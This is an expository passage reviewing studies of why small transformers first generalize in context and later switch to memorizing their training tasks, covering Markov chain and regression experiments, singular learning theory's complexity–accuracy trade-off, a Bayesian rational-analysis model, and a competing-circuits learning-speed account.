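Both unigram predictors score 0 because they depend only on the state frequencies, which shuffling doesn't change. After shuffling, each state follows the current one about as often as it occurs overall, so bigram inference produces a matrix close to Π\* and scores near 1. Bigram retrieval also scores high, because it usually can't identify the right stored chain from the shuffled transitions.

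The second test measures whether the network leans on its training list. Park and colleagues drew a fresh list with the same number of chains, and took a test chain from neither list. They then checked which list contained the closest match to the network's matrix:

$$\text{retrieval}=1-\frac{\min_{T\in\text{training list}}\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert\hat T)}{\min_{T\in\text{fresh list}}\mathrm{KL}(T\Vert\hat T)},$$

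again averaged and limited to the range from 0 to 1. A network that ignores its list has no reason to be closer to either one, so the ratio is about 1 and the score about 0. A network that reproduces a stored matrix exactly scores 1. The two lists have to be equally long because a longer list is more likely to contain a close match by chance.

| Bigram use | Retrieval | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | unigram inference |
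| low | high | unigram retrieval |
| high | low | bigram inference |
| high | high | bigram retrieval |

The retrieval test can miss networks that use the list. If a network spreads its weight over many stored chains, the blend may not be close to any one of them, and the score will be low. Park and colleagues therefore also compared the network's predictions directly with those of each predictor, and this supported the same division into four regions.

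### The map of training time and number of chains

Plotted against M and the number of training steps, the two scores divide the map into four regions, one for each predictor. Bigram use appears at every M after enough training. Networks with few chains end up using retrieval, and those with many chains end up using inference. Park and colleagues also fitted each network's output as a weighted mix of the four predictors, which gives the order in which each predictor dominates:

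| Number of chains | Order during training |
|---|---|
| 4 | unigram inference, unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval |
| 64 | unigram inference, bigram inference, bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | unigram inference, bigram inference |

The network trained on 128 chains shows transience clearly. At about step 600, its error fell sharply on both training and new chains as it began to use bigram inference. The error on training chains then kept falling slowly, while the error on new chains rose again. Park and colleagues found this pattern for most values of M between 32 and 1,024.

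At step 839, the results looked like the task-diversity threshold in regression. The error on new chains declined slowly as the number of training chains, M, grew to 64. It then fell abruptly, and networks trained on more than 64 chains did almost equally well on training chains and new ones. But many of these networks later lost their accuracy on new chains, so the threshold moved to larger M with further training, as it did in regression.

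Even at one point in training, the predictor that a network most resembles can also depend on the length of the context. With 16 chains, late in training, the error on new chains first rose and then fell as the context grew. Park and colleagues argue that this happens because the network relies on bigram retrieval in short contexts, which picks out an unsuitable stored chain, and relies more on unigram inference in longer ones.

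The map changed little when batches contained 64 or 256 sequences, or when the learning rate rose gradually at the start of training and fell at the end. Changing how the network represents position had a larger effect. The main experiments used rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between two positions. When Park and colleagues replaced them with a separate learned vector for each position, bigram inference appeared much later. With learned vectors and 128 chains, the network used unigram retrieval for a long time before either bigram method emerged.

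In that run, the arrival of bigram inference changed the error only slightly on training chains but a great deal on new chains. The training loss can therefore look smooth while the network switches to a method that generalizes very differently.

In another variation, Park and colleagues made bigrams easier to use by giving the network inputs that each encoded the latest transition as well as the current state, so it could count transitions without first building an induction head. The unigram retrieval stage disappeared. This fits the results of Edelman and colleagues, who shortened the unigram stage by making unigrams less useful, because in both cases the stage depends on bigrams being harder to learn.

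### The replication

Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four regions with a similar two-layer network. They call unigram and bigram inference 1-Gen and 2-Gen, and unigram and bigram retrieval 1-Mem and 2-Mem. They trained networks on 8 to 1,024 chains, doubling the number each time, and each longer list of chains included all the shorter ones. Each run lasted a million steps, about nine times as long as those of Park and colleagues.

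Instead of the two tests, they measured the distance from the network's predictions to each predictor's:

$$D=\tfrac12\big\langle \mathrm{KL}(\text{predictor}\,\Vert\,\text{network})\big\rangle_{\text{training chains}}+\tfrac12\big\langle \mathrm{KL}(\text{predictor}\,\Vert\,\text{network})\big\rangle_{\text{new chains}} .$$

Here the divergence is an average over all positions in the sequence. Including new chains matters because, with a long context, the two bigram predictors nearly agree on training chains and differ clearly only on new ones.

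The training loss also plateaued near the values that the formulas give for the predictors. With few chains, it flattened briefly near the loss of unigram retrieval and then converged to that of bigram retrieval. With many chains, it dropped abruptly to the loss of bigram inference. With an intermediate number of chains, it made the same abrupt drop but then kept falling toward the loss of bigram retrieval, while the loss on new chains rose.

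These plateaus are separate evidence from the distances. A network could have the same loss as a predictor while making different predictions, but it is unlikely to match both the loss and the predictions by accident. The evidence is weakest early in training with many chains, when the networks resembled both unigram inference and unigram retrieval because these predictors are each fairly close to a uniform guess.

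Networks trained on few chains moved gradually between the two ways of memorizing, from unigram to bigram retrieval, whereas the change from unigram to bigram inference was sharp. Gibson and colleagues found all four regions in nearly every variation of the network and data they tried. The main exception was a one-layer network, which never reached either bigram method. When they used chains with sparse transitions, where most moves are very unlikely, the training loss still indicated bigram retrieval but the distance did not. They suspect that the ideal predictor's extreme probabilities on new chains distort the comparison.

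The replication and the original differ on where transience begins. Gibson and colleagues put the lower limit near 94 chains, while Park and colleagues report some transience from about 32. Their sequences were half as long and the learning rate differed, so the two limits need not match.

### Compared with regression

In both tasks, the general method appears and then fades during training when M is intermediate. With smaller M, networks never come close to the generalizing predictor, while with larger M they still resemble it when training stops.

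In the regression task, a network can use either ridge or dMMSE. In the Markov chain task, solutions differ both in whether they use unigram or bigram statistics and in whether they use the stored training chains. The gap between error on training chains and error on new chains, a common measure of generalization, is therefore ambiguous. Unigram and bigram inference each do about equally well on both sets of chains, but unigram inference is much less accurate. A small gap shows only that the network is not using the stored chains. Showing that it has learned bigram inference, the generalizing predictor, also requires low error on new chains.

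The timing differs too. The regression networks moved toward ridge and then back, and they came closest to it later when the list was longer. In the Markov chain task, bigram inference appears suddenly, at about the same step for every M large enough to produce it, and then fades slowly. In a run with 64 chains and one attention head per layer, Park and colleagues found that bigram inference was dominant at step 855 and bigram retrieval at step 110,133.

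The networks that Edelman and colleagues trained made the same sudden jump with no list of chains to memorize. The jump therefore does not require competition with memorized chains. It probably comes from the difficulty of building an induction head, whose two layers are useful only together. The slow decline occurs only when there is a list.

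## The view that training trades simplicity for accuracy

A bias toward simplicity favours ridge, and pressure to reduce the training loss favours dMMSE. Carroll et al. and Wurgaft et al. argue that both act throughout training and that the balance between them shifts. The bias toward simplicity matters most while the network has trained on little data. As data accumulate, dMMSE's small advantage in accuracy adds up until it outweighs that bias.

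In Bayesian inference, the initial preference for one hypothesis stays fixed while evidence accumulates, so enough data can overcome it. Suppose someone gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that a coin is fair rather than biased to land heads 60% of the time. If the coin really is biased, each toss shifts the log-odds toward the truth by about 0.02 on average. The initial log-odds are 6.9, so the two hypotheses become equally likely after about 340 tosses.

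Ridge and dMMSE use Bayes' rule to infer which task produced a sequence. The trade-off view also applies the rule to training as a whole, with ridge and dMMSE as the competing hypotheses.

### Complexity as volume

Carroll and colleagues take their mathematics from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are models of this kind. After n samples, a Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights w a probability proportional to φ(w) exp(−nℓ(w)), where φ is the prior and ℓ is the average negative log-likelihood of the samples. (With normal noise, this is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant.) The probability of a whole region U of weight space is then proportional to

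$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-n\ell(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

A region can have a high probability because its best weights fit the data very well, or because it contains a great many weights that fit nearly as well. The local learning coefficient measures the second property. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume V(ε) of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, this volume follows

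$$V(\varepsilon)\propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases, and the exponent λ is the coefficient.

Two losses with two weights each illustrate λ. For the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes and very flat around them, and its λ is only 1/4. Halving ε halves the area for the first loss but shrinks it by only about 16% for the second. Lau and colleagues therefore interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when ε halves. In an ordinary model with d parameters and no flat directions, λ is d/2. Each flat direction lowers it, so λ acts as a count of the parameters a solution uses.

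The coefficient enters the probability of a region through a short argument. Around a solution u, weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, because the exponential suppresses them. The rest occupy a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nℓ(u)) · n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is

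$$-\log Z_n(U)\approx n\,\ell(u)+\lambda(u)\log n .$$

This quantity is the free energy of the region, and regions with lower free energy are more probable. The full theorem has further terms that grow no faster than log log n.

### The odds between ridge and dMMSE

Carroll and colleagues apply the formula to two regions, one around weights that implement ridge and one around weights that implement dMMSE. Let Δℓ be ridge's loss minus dMMSE's, and let Δλ be dMMSE's coefficient minus ridge's. Subtracting the two free energies gives

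$$\log\frac{p_n(\text{dMMSE})}{p_n(\text{ridge})}\approx n\,\Delta\ell-\Delta\lambda\,\log n .$$

The accuracy term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. If dMMSE is both more accurate and more complex, ridge is more probable at first and dMMSE becomes more probable once

$$\frac{n}{\log n}>\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

With an invented loss gap of 0.01 and an invented complexity gap of 50, the two methods draw level near n = 54,500:

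| Samples | Accuracy term | Complexity term | Log-odds for dMMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | −361 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | +424 |

Halving the loss gap to 0.005 moves the switch to about 117,000 samples. The number of samples needed more than doubles because the complexity term keeps growing in the meantime. Doubling the complexity gap to 100 would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the two gaps matters.

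In this example the log-odds rise from −5 to +5 within about 1,100 samples, so a strictly Bayesian learner would switch methods almost at once. The transformers instead shift gradually from one method to the other over thousands of training steps. The formula can therefore explain the order in which the methods appear better than it can explain how quickly the transformers switch between them.

### Few, intermediate and many tasks

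Carroll and colleagues use the formula to explain why the outcome depends on M, the number of training tasks. With very few tasks, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate than ridge. If there is only one task, for example, the network can multiply each input by a fixed vector and ignore the examples in context, whereas ridge has to solve a new regression problem for every sequence. Both terms then favour dMMSE, so training should lead directly to it.

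With an intermediate number of tasks M, dMMSE is still more accurate than ridge, but its longer list of tasks makes it more complex. Training should move toward ridge first and toward dMMSE later. This switch should come later as M grows, because the loss gap shrinks and the complexity gap widens. With many tasks, the switch should take so much data that a run of ordinary length would end near ridge.

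These three cases match the behaviour that Carroll and colleagues observed, but the match is not a strong test of the explanation because they already knew about transient ridge when they proposed it. The explanation also makes claims about the loss and complexity of the two solutions, which they could check separately.

As expected, the gap in loss between the two ideal predictors narrows as M grows, and by the end of training each network's loss was close to that of the predictor it resembled.

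### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume V(ε) directly in a space with 2.65 million dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander away from a trained solution w\*:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[\ell_n(w)\big]-\ell_n(w^*)\Big).$$

The average is over random weights near w\*, drawn with probability proportional to

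$$\exp\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

The constant β sets how strongly the sampling favours weights with low loss, and γ keeps the samples close to w\*. For a bowl-shaped loss with d parameters, sampling raises the loss by d/(2nβ) on average if the pull toward w\* is weak, so the estimate is d/2, the correct value. Flat directions lower the estimate because the weights can move along them without raising the loss.

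The sampler starts at w\* and takes many small steps, each combining a gradient computed on a random batch, a pull back toward w\* and random noise. Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known, and found it accurate in networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true values are unknown for most other networks, so they recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks.

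Carroll and colleagues ran eight chains of 4,000 steps for each network and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain. The coefficient depends on a network's architecture, so it is not defined for the ridge and dMMSE formulas themselves. They therefore took ridge's coefficient from the network that received a new task in every sequence, and dMMSE's from the fully trained networks that had few enough tasks to end near dMMSE.

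At the smallest values of M, dMMSE's coefficient was below ridge's. It rose with M and crossed ridge's at about the value where transience begins, as the explanation requires, but unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on more tasks may have learned an incomplete approximation of dMMSE.

The plateau is a smaller problem for the explanation of the intermediate case than for the explanation of the case with many tasks. The invented example shows that a shrinking loss gap delays the switch even if the complexity gap stays the same. But the explanation for many tasks requires dMMSE to be much more complex than ridge in that case, and no measurement supports this. Networks trained on many tasks never reached dMMSE, so Carroll and colleagues had no weights on which to measure its coefficient.

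The estimates for short lists are also somewhat uncertain. A standard statistical test indicated that most of the sampling chains had not settled. Carroll and colleagues discounted this result because the remaining drift was small, below 2% in 22 of the 25 cases they checked. The exceptions were mainly finished networks with few tasks, the ones used to estimate dMMSE's coefficient.

### Complexity during training

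A network that switches from ridge to dMMSE should become more complex. Carroll and colleagues tested this by estimating the coefficient throughout training. For some of the shorter lists that produce transience, the coefficient rose sharply near the point where the loss on new tasks was lowest. For longer lists, the rise was weaker or absent. The coefficient also fell late in training in every network, including the one with no list, so another change in the weights may have hidden the increase.

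The timing fits the explanation more consistently. In all four network sizes that Carroll and colleagues tried, loss on new tasks reached its lowest point later as M grew, over the range of M that produced transience. In the main network, that point moved by only about 700 steps as M rose from 16 to 46, then jumped from step 3,300 to step 9,200 at M = 64.

The formula also assumes that ridge is a local minimum, where no small change in the weights reduces the loss. A network there could move to dMMSE only if the randomness of the batches pushed it out. If the loss instead falls steadily as the network leaves, the ridge-like weights are not a minimum and the formula applies to them only loosely. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that the solutions influencing the network during training may differ from the ones where it ends up.

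### Behaviour as a weighted average

Wurgaft and colleagues use the same trade-off to predict the network's outputs numerically. They borrow an approach from cognitive science called rational analysis, which explains behaviour as the best available response to the environment, given the learner's goal and limitations. In their model, a network's prediction is an average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, weighted by how probable each one is after training:

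$$h(s)=P_{\text{mem}}\,f_{\text{mem}}(s)+(1-P_{\text{mem}})\,f_{\text{gen}}(s).$$

In the one-dimensional example from the first section, ridge estimated w as 0.32 and dMMSE estimated it as 0.92 after one example from the new task. A network that weighted the two predictors equally would estimate 0.62. If the log-odds for dMMSE, the memorizing predictor, were 2, its weight would be 0.88 and the network would estimate 0.85.

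The network's behaviour then depends on a single number for each value of M and each length of training: the log-odds η, which determine the weight through

$$P_{\text{mem}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}} .$$

By Bayes' rule, η is the sum of a term for how much better the memorizing predictor explains the training data and a term for how plausible each predictor was before training.

### Deriving the odds

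An ideal Bayesian learner would extract all the information in every training sequence. Neural networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically falls as a power of the number of training steps N:

$$L(N)\approx L(\infty)+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} .$$

Wurgaft and colleagues use this curve to estimate how many sequences' worth of evidence the network has really absorbed. They add up the excess loss A/n^α over all steps n from 1 to N, then divide by the predictor's average loss. The sum grows in proportion to N^(1−α), so the effective amount of evidence is

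$$N_{\text{eff}}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where γ absorbs the constants. If α were 0.5, for example, a network would need four times as much training to double its evidence. The average loss in the denominator differs between the two predictors and changes with M, but the model treats γ as one number.

The prior comes from algorithmic information theory, which defines the complexity K of a procedure as the length of the shortest program that carries it out. A common prior gives each procedure the probability 2^(−K), so each extra bit of length halves the probability. Wurgaft and colleagues replace K with K^β, because the difficulty of implementing a procedure in a transformer need not be proportional to the length of its program.

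Subtracting the log-probabilities of the two predictors gives

$$\eta(N,M)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\Delta K(M),$$

$$\Delta K(M)=\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here ΔL is the generalizing predictor's loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. The network switches when η reaches zero, which happens at

$$N^*(M)=\left[\frac{\Delta K(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} .$$

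The exponent is greater than 1, so a small change in the loss gap can greatly change when the switch happens. With α = 0.5, halving the gap makes the switch four times as late. As M grows, ΔL shrinks and ΔK rises, and both changes delay the switch. A later section examines whether networks with long lists switch at the predicted times.

The length of the shortest program for a predictor is uncomputable, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compression. They took the Python code for each predictor, removed comments and extra whitespace, and added any stored data the predictor needs, such as the table of training tasks. They ran four compression programs on the result and kept the smallest output. Ridge's compressed size is the same at every M, while the memorizing predictor's grows with its table.

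The exponent β matters because the table quickly becomes large. A task vector of eight 32-bit numbers takes 256 bits, so a thousand uncompressed vectors take 256,000 bits. With β = 1, the prior odds against storing them would be roughly 2^256,000 to 1. With β = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the odds would be about 2^506 to 1.

### Three settings

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on small transformers in three settings, each with between 4 and 4,096 training tasks.

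The first setting simplifies the Markov chain task. Each task is an urn that holds 8, 12 or 16 types of ball in fixed proportions, and a sequence is a series of draws with replacement. The order of the draws carries no information, so the generalizing predictor is unigram inference with one added to every count. The memorizing predictor uses the same counts to weight the stored urns.

The second setting is the regression task in 8, 12 or 16 dimensions, with contexts of 16, 32 or 64 examples. The third is a classification task built from a fixed list of items, each with one of two labels. Each sequence contains noisy versions of several items with their labels, then a noisy version of one of them without its label. The generalizing predictor copies labels from similar items in the context, while the memorizing predictor looks the item up in its stored list without using the context.

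Transience appeared in all three settings. The urn experiments used a one-layer transformer, which cannot form an induction head, so transience does not depend on that circuit. Wurgaft and colleagues see this as a reason to look for an explanation at a higher level than the circuits of any one task.

### How well the model fits

For each combination of network width, context length and task dimension, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks on different numbers of tasks. They compared the model's predictions with the networks' over a grid of values of M and N. They computed the loss gap and the compressed sizes from the predictors, so they only had to fit α, β and γ. They fitted these on 80% of the grid and tested the model on the other 20%.

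The results cover 72 grids. In regression, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance (R²) in the networks' outputs. Its agreement with the networks averaged 0.92 in classification, and its rank correlation with them averaged 0.97 in the urn task. The researchers also measured whether each network was closer to the memorizing or the generalizing predictor. They had not fitted the model to this score, but the weight P_mem correlated with it at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings.

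Part of the model's appeal is that it needs only three fitted numbers for each grid. Park and colleagues had also described networks as mixtures of predictors, but they fitted the mixing weights separately for each M and each moment in training. That approach would often require more than 900 fitted numbers for one grid, and it could not predict the weights at points where they had not been fitted.

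All three parameters were necessary. The penalty on long lists was far too severe without β, and the model switched to memorizing much too quickly without α. The fitted β was smaller in wider networks, which suggests they penalize complexity less.

The R² in regression is weaker evidence than it appears, because it is computed on sequences from the training tasks, where ridge and dMMSE give nearly the same predictions once the context is long enough. Any mixture of the two would match the network on those predictions, so even badly chosen weights would explain much of the variance. The correlations with the distance score are more informative, because they depend on where the network lies between the two predictors.

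Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet fit their model to sequences from new tasks. The model therefore accounts for transience only indirectly, through a change in how the network handles familiar tasks.

### Where the model needs help

The model does not cover the start of training. At N = 0, before any data, the prior alone sets the weights, so the formula would predict that an untrained network generalizes well. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the model only once the network is close to some mixture of the two predictors, and they chose the cutoff by hand. The prior explains why ridge is more probable than dMMSE early on, but not how the network learns ridge or how long that takes. For the Markov chain task, they expect that the model would also have to include the unigram predictors.

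The compression measure also failed in part of the classification experiments. With 16-dimensional items and a short list, the transformers behaved almost exactly like the memorizing predictor, even though memorizing lowered the loss very little. In the model, this would mean that storing a few items is much simpler for a transformer than copying labels from the context, but the two programs had roughly the same compressed size. To correct for this, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in the three affected conditions. The fit improved, though the model still gave too little weight to memorizing on some short lists.

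The model also fits some networks poorly late in training. It implies that the weight on the memorizing predictor should approach 1 whenever that predictor has the lower loss, but at a constant learning rate, some networks stayed between the two predictors. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes brought them closer to the predicted path. In regression, this worked with a 500-step learning-rate warmup but failed with a 5,000-step one.

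### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

Both versions of the trade-off use formulas for a Bayesian learner, which updates probabilities, but gradient descent does not. A Bayesian learner weighs every region of weight space at once, while a network in training has one set of weights and can move only to nearby ones. The network might therefore settle on ridge because ridge is easy to reach, regardless of its posterior probability. Also, n in the free energy formula is the size of a dataset, so treating it as a measure of training time is an extra assumption.

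Carroll and colleagues accept this objection and use the formula only for qualitative predictions. They propose that gradient descent follows some similar, still unknown principle that depends mainly on the loss and the local learning coefficient. They base this partly on the study of dynamical systems, where flat directions around an equilibrium affect the paths that pass near it.

They also rely on earlier work with a small network that represents many features in a few dimensions. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues showed that with two dimensions the Bayesian posterior jumps between arrangements of weights that form regular polygons. With few samples, it favours low-complexity arrangements even if their loss is high. They proposed that sudden changes during gradient descent have an underlying Bayesian transition.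 Their experiments supported this, with the network's loss falling and its complexity rising in steps during training.

Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (a setting that carries part of each weight change over to the next step). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced solutions with a lower coefficient and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This supports part of the analogy, because it shows that gradient descent can favour simple solutions in the sense that the coefficient measures. It also shows the analogy's limits, because the strength of this preference depended on training settings that are not in the free energy formula.

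Wurgaft and colleagues reply differently. Rational analysis describes what a learner does without specifying how, so their model requires only that the network behave as if it weighed the two predictors. The model uses α to account for the inefficiency of gradient descent. Based on the model's fit, they cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, given a bias toward simplicity and inefficient use of data. But they note that their current assumptions do not account for the networks that stop partway to memorizing.

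### Two measures of complexity

The two versions agree that complexity holds back memorizing, but they measure it in different ways.

| | Carroll and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | regions of weight space | the two ideal predictors |
| Measure of complexity | local learning coefficient of trained networks | compressed size of code and stored tasks |
| Depends on the architecture | yes | only through the fitted β |
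| Growth of the evidence | proportional to n | proportional to N^(1−α) |
| Growth of the penalty | proportional to log n | none |
| Type of prediction | order of events | numerical outputs |

The local learning coefficient reflects how complex a solution is for a particular network, but researchers can estimate it only after a network has learned the solution. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that this limits Carroll and colleagues to a qualitative analysis. Researchers can compute the length of compressed code for any predictor at any M, but a short Python program may be hard for a transformer to implement. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a crucial limitation of their analysis and suggest that measures such as the local learning coefficient could improve it.

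A mathematical result connects the coefficient to compression. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender who first transmits a model and then transmits n data points encoded with that model. Assuming that the model class contains the true distribution, they prove that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by

$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$$

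plus a bounded term, where m is a whole number that also comes from the shape of the loss around the solution. The leading term is the complexity term in the free energy. It represents the cost of describing the weights precisely enough for n data points, and this cost is low when many nearby weights would do equally well.

Urdshals and colleagues also compared the two quantities in the Pythia family of language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with larger estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress without losing accuracy. When compression meant storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training.

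This makes the coefficient more credible as a measure of complexity, but the two versions of the trade-off may still measure different things. Urdshals and colleagues compressed the weights of trained networks, while Wurgaft and colleagues compressed source code and a table of tasks. In the regression task, the compressed table keeps growing as M increases, whereas the coefficient of the networks that memorized levelled off above 32 tasks. If the coefficient is accurate, a longer list adds less complexity to a transformer than the size of the table suggests. If the networks had learned only part of dMMSE, the plateau is weak evidence of how much complexity the full list would add.

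The measures also differ when the list of tasks is short. Carroll and colleagues found that memorizing a few tasks was simpler than ridge regression for their networks. The compressed sizes did not reflect a similar advantage in the classification task, so Wurgaft and colleagues had to correct them by hand.

### What a good fit can establish

A model with adjustable parameters can fit the data without describing what produced them. Turnbull and Simon raise this point when contrasting their explanation with earlier ones, emphasizing that "we make no curve fits on training trajectories". They derive transience from simple models with fixed features, which cannot form new circuits, and they treat ridge as a stage on the way to memorizing rather than a competing solution.

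The objection is stronger against some parts of the model than others. The loss gap and the compressed sizes come from the predictors, so α, β and γ cannot produce an arbitrary relation between M and the network's behaviour. The dependence on training time is easier to match, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted both α and γ to the trained networks, and many processes that gradually replace one method with another follow an S-shaped curve. To test the predicted shape of this curve, they kept the fitted α and fitted three more numbers to each training run.

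The weighted average also does not show that a network contains two separate methods, because a single method that changed gradually from ridge into dMMSE could produce the same kind of intermediate outputs.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the model probably captures something real because its predictions are accurate across three settings and 72 grids. They acknowledge that the model does not explain how gradient descent produces the trade-off or how the network combines the two predictors when it processes a sequence. They write that researchers would have to study the learning dynamics or examine the circuits inside the network to answer those questions.

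## The view that circuits compete on speed

The trade-off view compares finished solutions by their accuracy and complexity, while a rival view compares how quickly they develop. Several circuits begin to form at the same time, and the first one that predicts well removes much of the error that the others would have learned from. If the general circuit forms first, the network can handle new tasks. A slower memorizing circuit that reaches a lower loss can still replace it later. On this view, the general method comes first because gradient descent builds it quickly, whether or not it is simpler.

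### A network with separate parts

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, worked out this idea for a classification task. Before training, they drew M random vectors, or items, and gave each one a random label, +1 or −1. Each sequence held N = 100 labelled items from the list, followed by a copy of one of them without its label, which the network had to supply. (In this section N is the length of the context, not the number of training steps.)

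The network can find the matching item in the context and read off its label, which also works for new items, or it can store the label of every item on the list in its weights. A transformer with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP memorized the labels when M, the number of items on the list, was far below about 10,000, and used the context when M was far above that.

To find out why, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model that gives each method its own part. An MLP sees only the final item, x, and produces a score z_MLP. An attention head searches the context and produces a second score,

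$$z_{\text{att}}=w\,\frac{\sum_{j} e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot x}\,\ell_j}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta\,x_k\cdot x}},$$

where x_j and ℓ_j are the items in the context and their labels. The number β sets how strongly the head favours items that resemble the final one, and w sets how much the label it finds counts. The model adds the two scores and converts the total into a probability for the label +1, using the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The in-context part works once β and w are both large, but both start near zero.

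### How memorizing slows the in-context part

Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{\beta}-c_2w\big),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the MLP. At first the MLP does no better than chance, so c₁ is ½. As the MLP memorizes the list, c₁ falls toward zero and the in-context part learns more slowly. When c₁ has fallen to 0.05, for example, the in-context part learns at a tenth of its original speed. If the MLP memorizes the whole list first, no error remains to train the in-context part, and it never forms.

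By contrast, the MLP at this stage memorizes as fast as it would without the in-context part, because the attention head barely affects the loss until it can find the matching item. The factor e^β also makes the head's growth accelerate, which produces a long plateau followed by a sudden jump in accuracy on new items.

If the MLP contributes nothing, the in-context part forms after a time of about

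$$t_{\text{ICL}}\approx\sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-\beta_0},$$

where β₀ is the starting value of β. Memorizing cuts the available time short. Nguyen and Reddy measure what remains by

$$I_M=2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\,dt,$$

which counts training time at full weight while the MLP is guessing and at less weight as it memorizes. The in-context part forms if t_ICL is less than I_M.

This condition separates limited capacity from slow learning as reasons why a long list might lead to generalization. An MLP too small to store the list would always leave some error, so I_M would be infinite and the in-context part would eventually form. If the MLP can store the list, I_M is finite and the outcome depends on which part learns faster. Nguyen and Reddy trained MLPs in isolation on lists of 500 to 50,000 items and found that I_M was finite and grew roughly as M^0.7, so the MLPs could store the lists but took longer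 to learn the longer ones.

Since t_ICL is proportional to N, the two times are equal at a threshold M\* that satisfies

$$M^*\propto N^{1/0.7}\approx N^{1.43}.$$

Doubling the context should therefore raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. When Nguyen and Reddy varied N in the original transformer, they measured an exponent of 1.41. This is a demanding test because the prediction came from MLPs that had no attention layer and were given no context.

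The race also explains why networks with the same M can end up with different methods, because the factor e^(−β₀) makes the formation time very sensitive to the random starting weights. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold, at M = 9,666. Most either learned to use the context early or had not done so after about 450,000 steps.

A small bias in the data helps the in-context part start learning. Most contexts contain more of one label than the other by chance, and the final item is more likely to have the more common label. Giving weight to the labels in the context therefore helps a little, even before attention can find the right item. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 of each label in every context, this advantage disappeared. The threshold rose sharply, and many networks never learned to use the context.

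### Why the in-context part fades

Once the in-context part has formed, it slows memorizing in return. The loss is then approximately

$$L\approx c_3\,e^{-w}+\frac{\rho}{2}w^2 .$$

c₃ measures how much the MLP still has to memorize, and falls from near 1 toward zero. The second term is weight decay, which pulls w toward zero with strength ρ. A large w makes the MLP's gradient very small because of the factor e^(−w), but the MLP continues to memorize.

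Without weight decay, w keeps growing and the in-context part never fades. With weight decay, w settles where

$$w\,e^{w}=\frac{c_3}{\rho}.$$

If ρ is 0.001, for example, w falls from about 5.2 at c₃ = 1 to about 1.7 at c₃ = 0.01 and about 0.6 at c₃ = 0.001. As the MLP memorizes the list, the attention head reduces the loss by less and less, and weight decay shrinks the head. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced transience in both the simplified model and the one-layer transformer by applying stronger weight decay to the attention head than to the MLP.

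This explanation does not transfer directly to regression or Markov chains. In the classification task, the context always contains the answer, so the in-context method can be as accurate as memorizing, and only weight decay favours a switch to memorizing. In regression and Markov chains, the memorizing predictor has a lower training loss than the generalizing one, so the loss favours the switch with or without weight decay.

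### Fitting a network as a mix of four algorithms

An ordinary transformer does not come with labelled parts. Park and colleagues therefore looked for competition in the outputs of their Markov chain networks. At each stage of training, they found the mix of the four reference predictors that came closest to the network's own predictions:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb E\Big[\Big(p_{\text{net}}(x)-\sum_a w_a\,p_a(x)\Big)^2\Big],\qquad w_a\ge 0,\quad \sum_a w_a=1 .$$

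Negative weights are ruled out so that two predictors cannot cancel each other's errors. The best mix matched the networks almost exactly.

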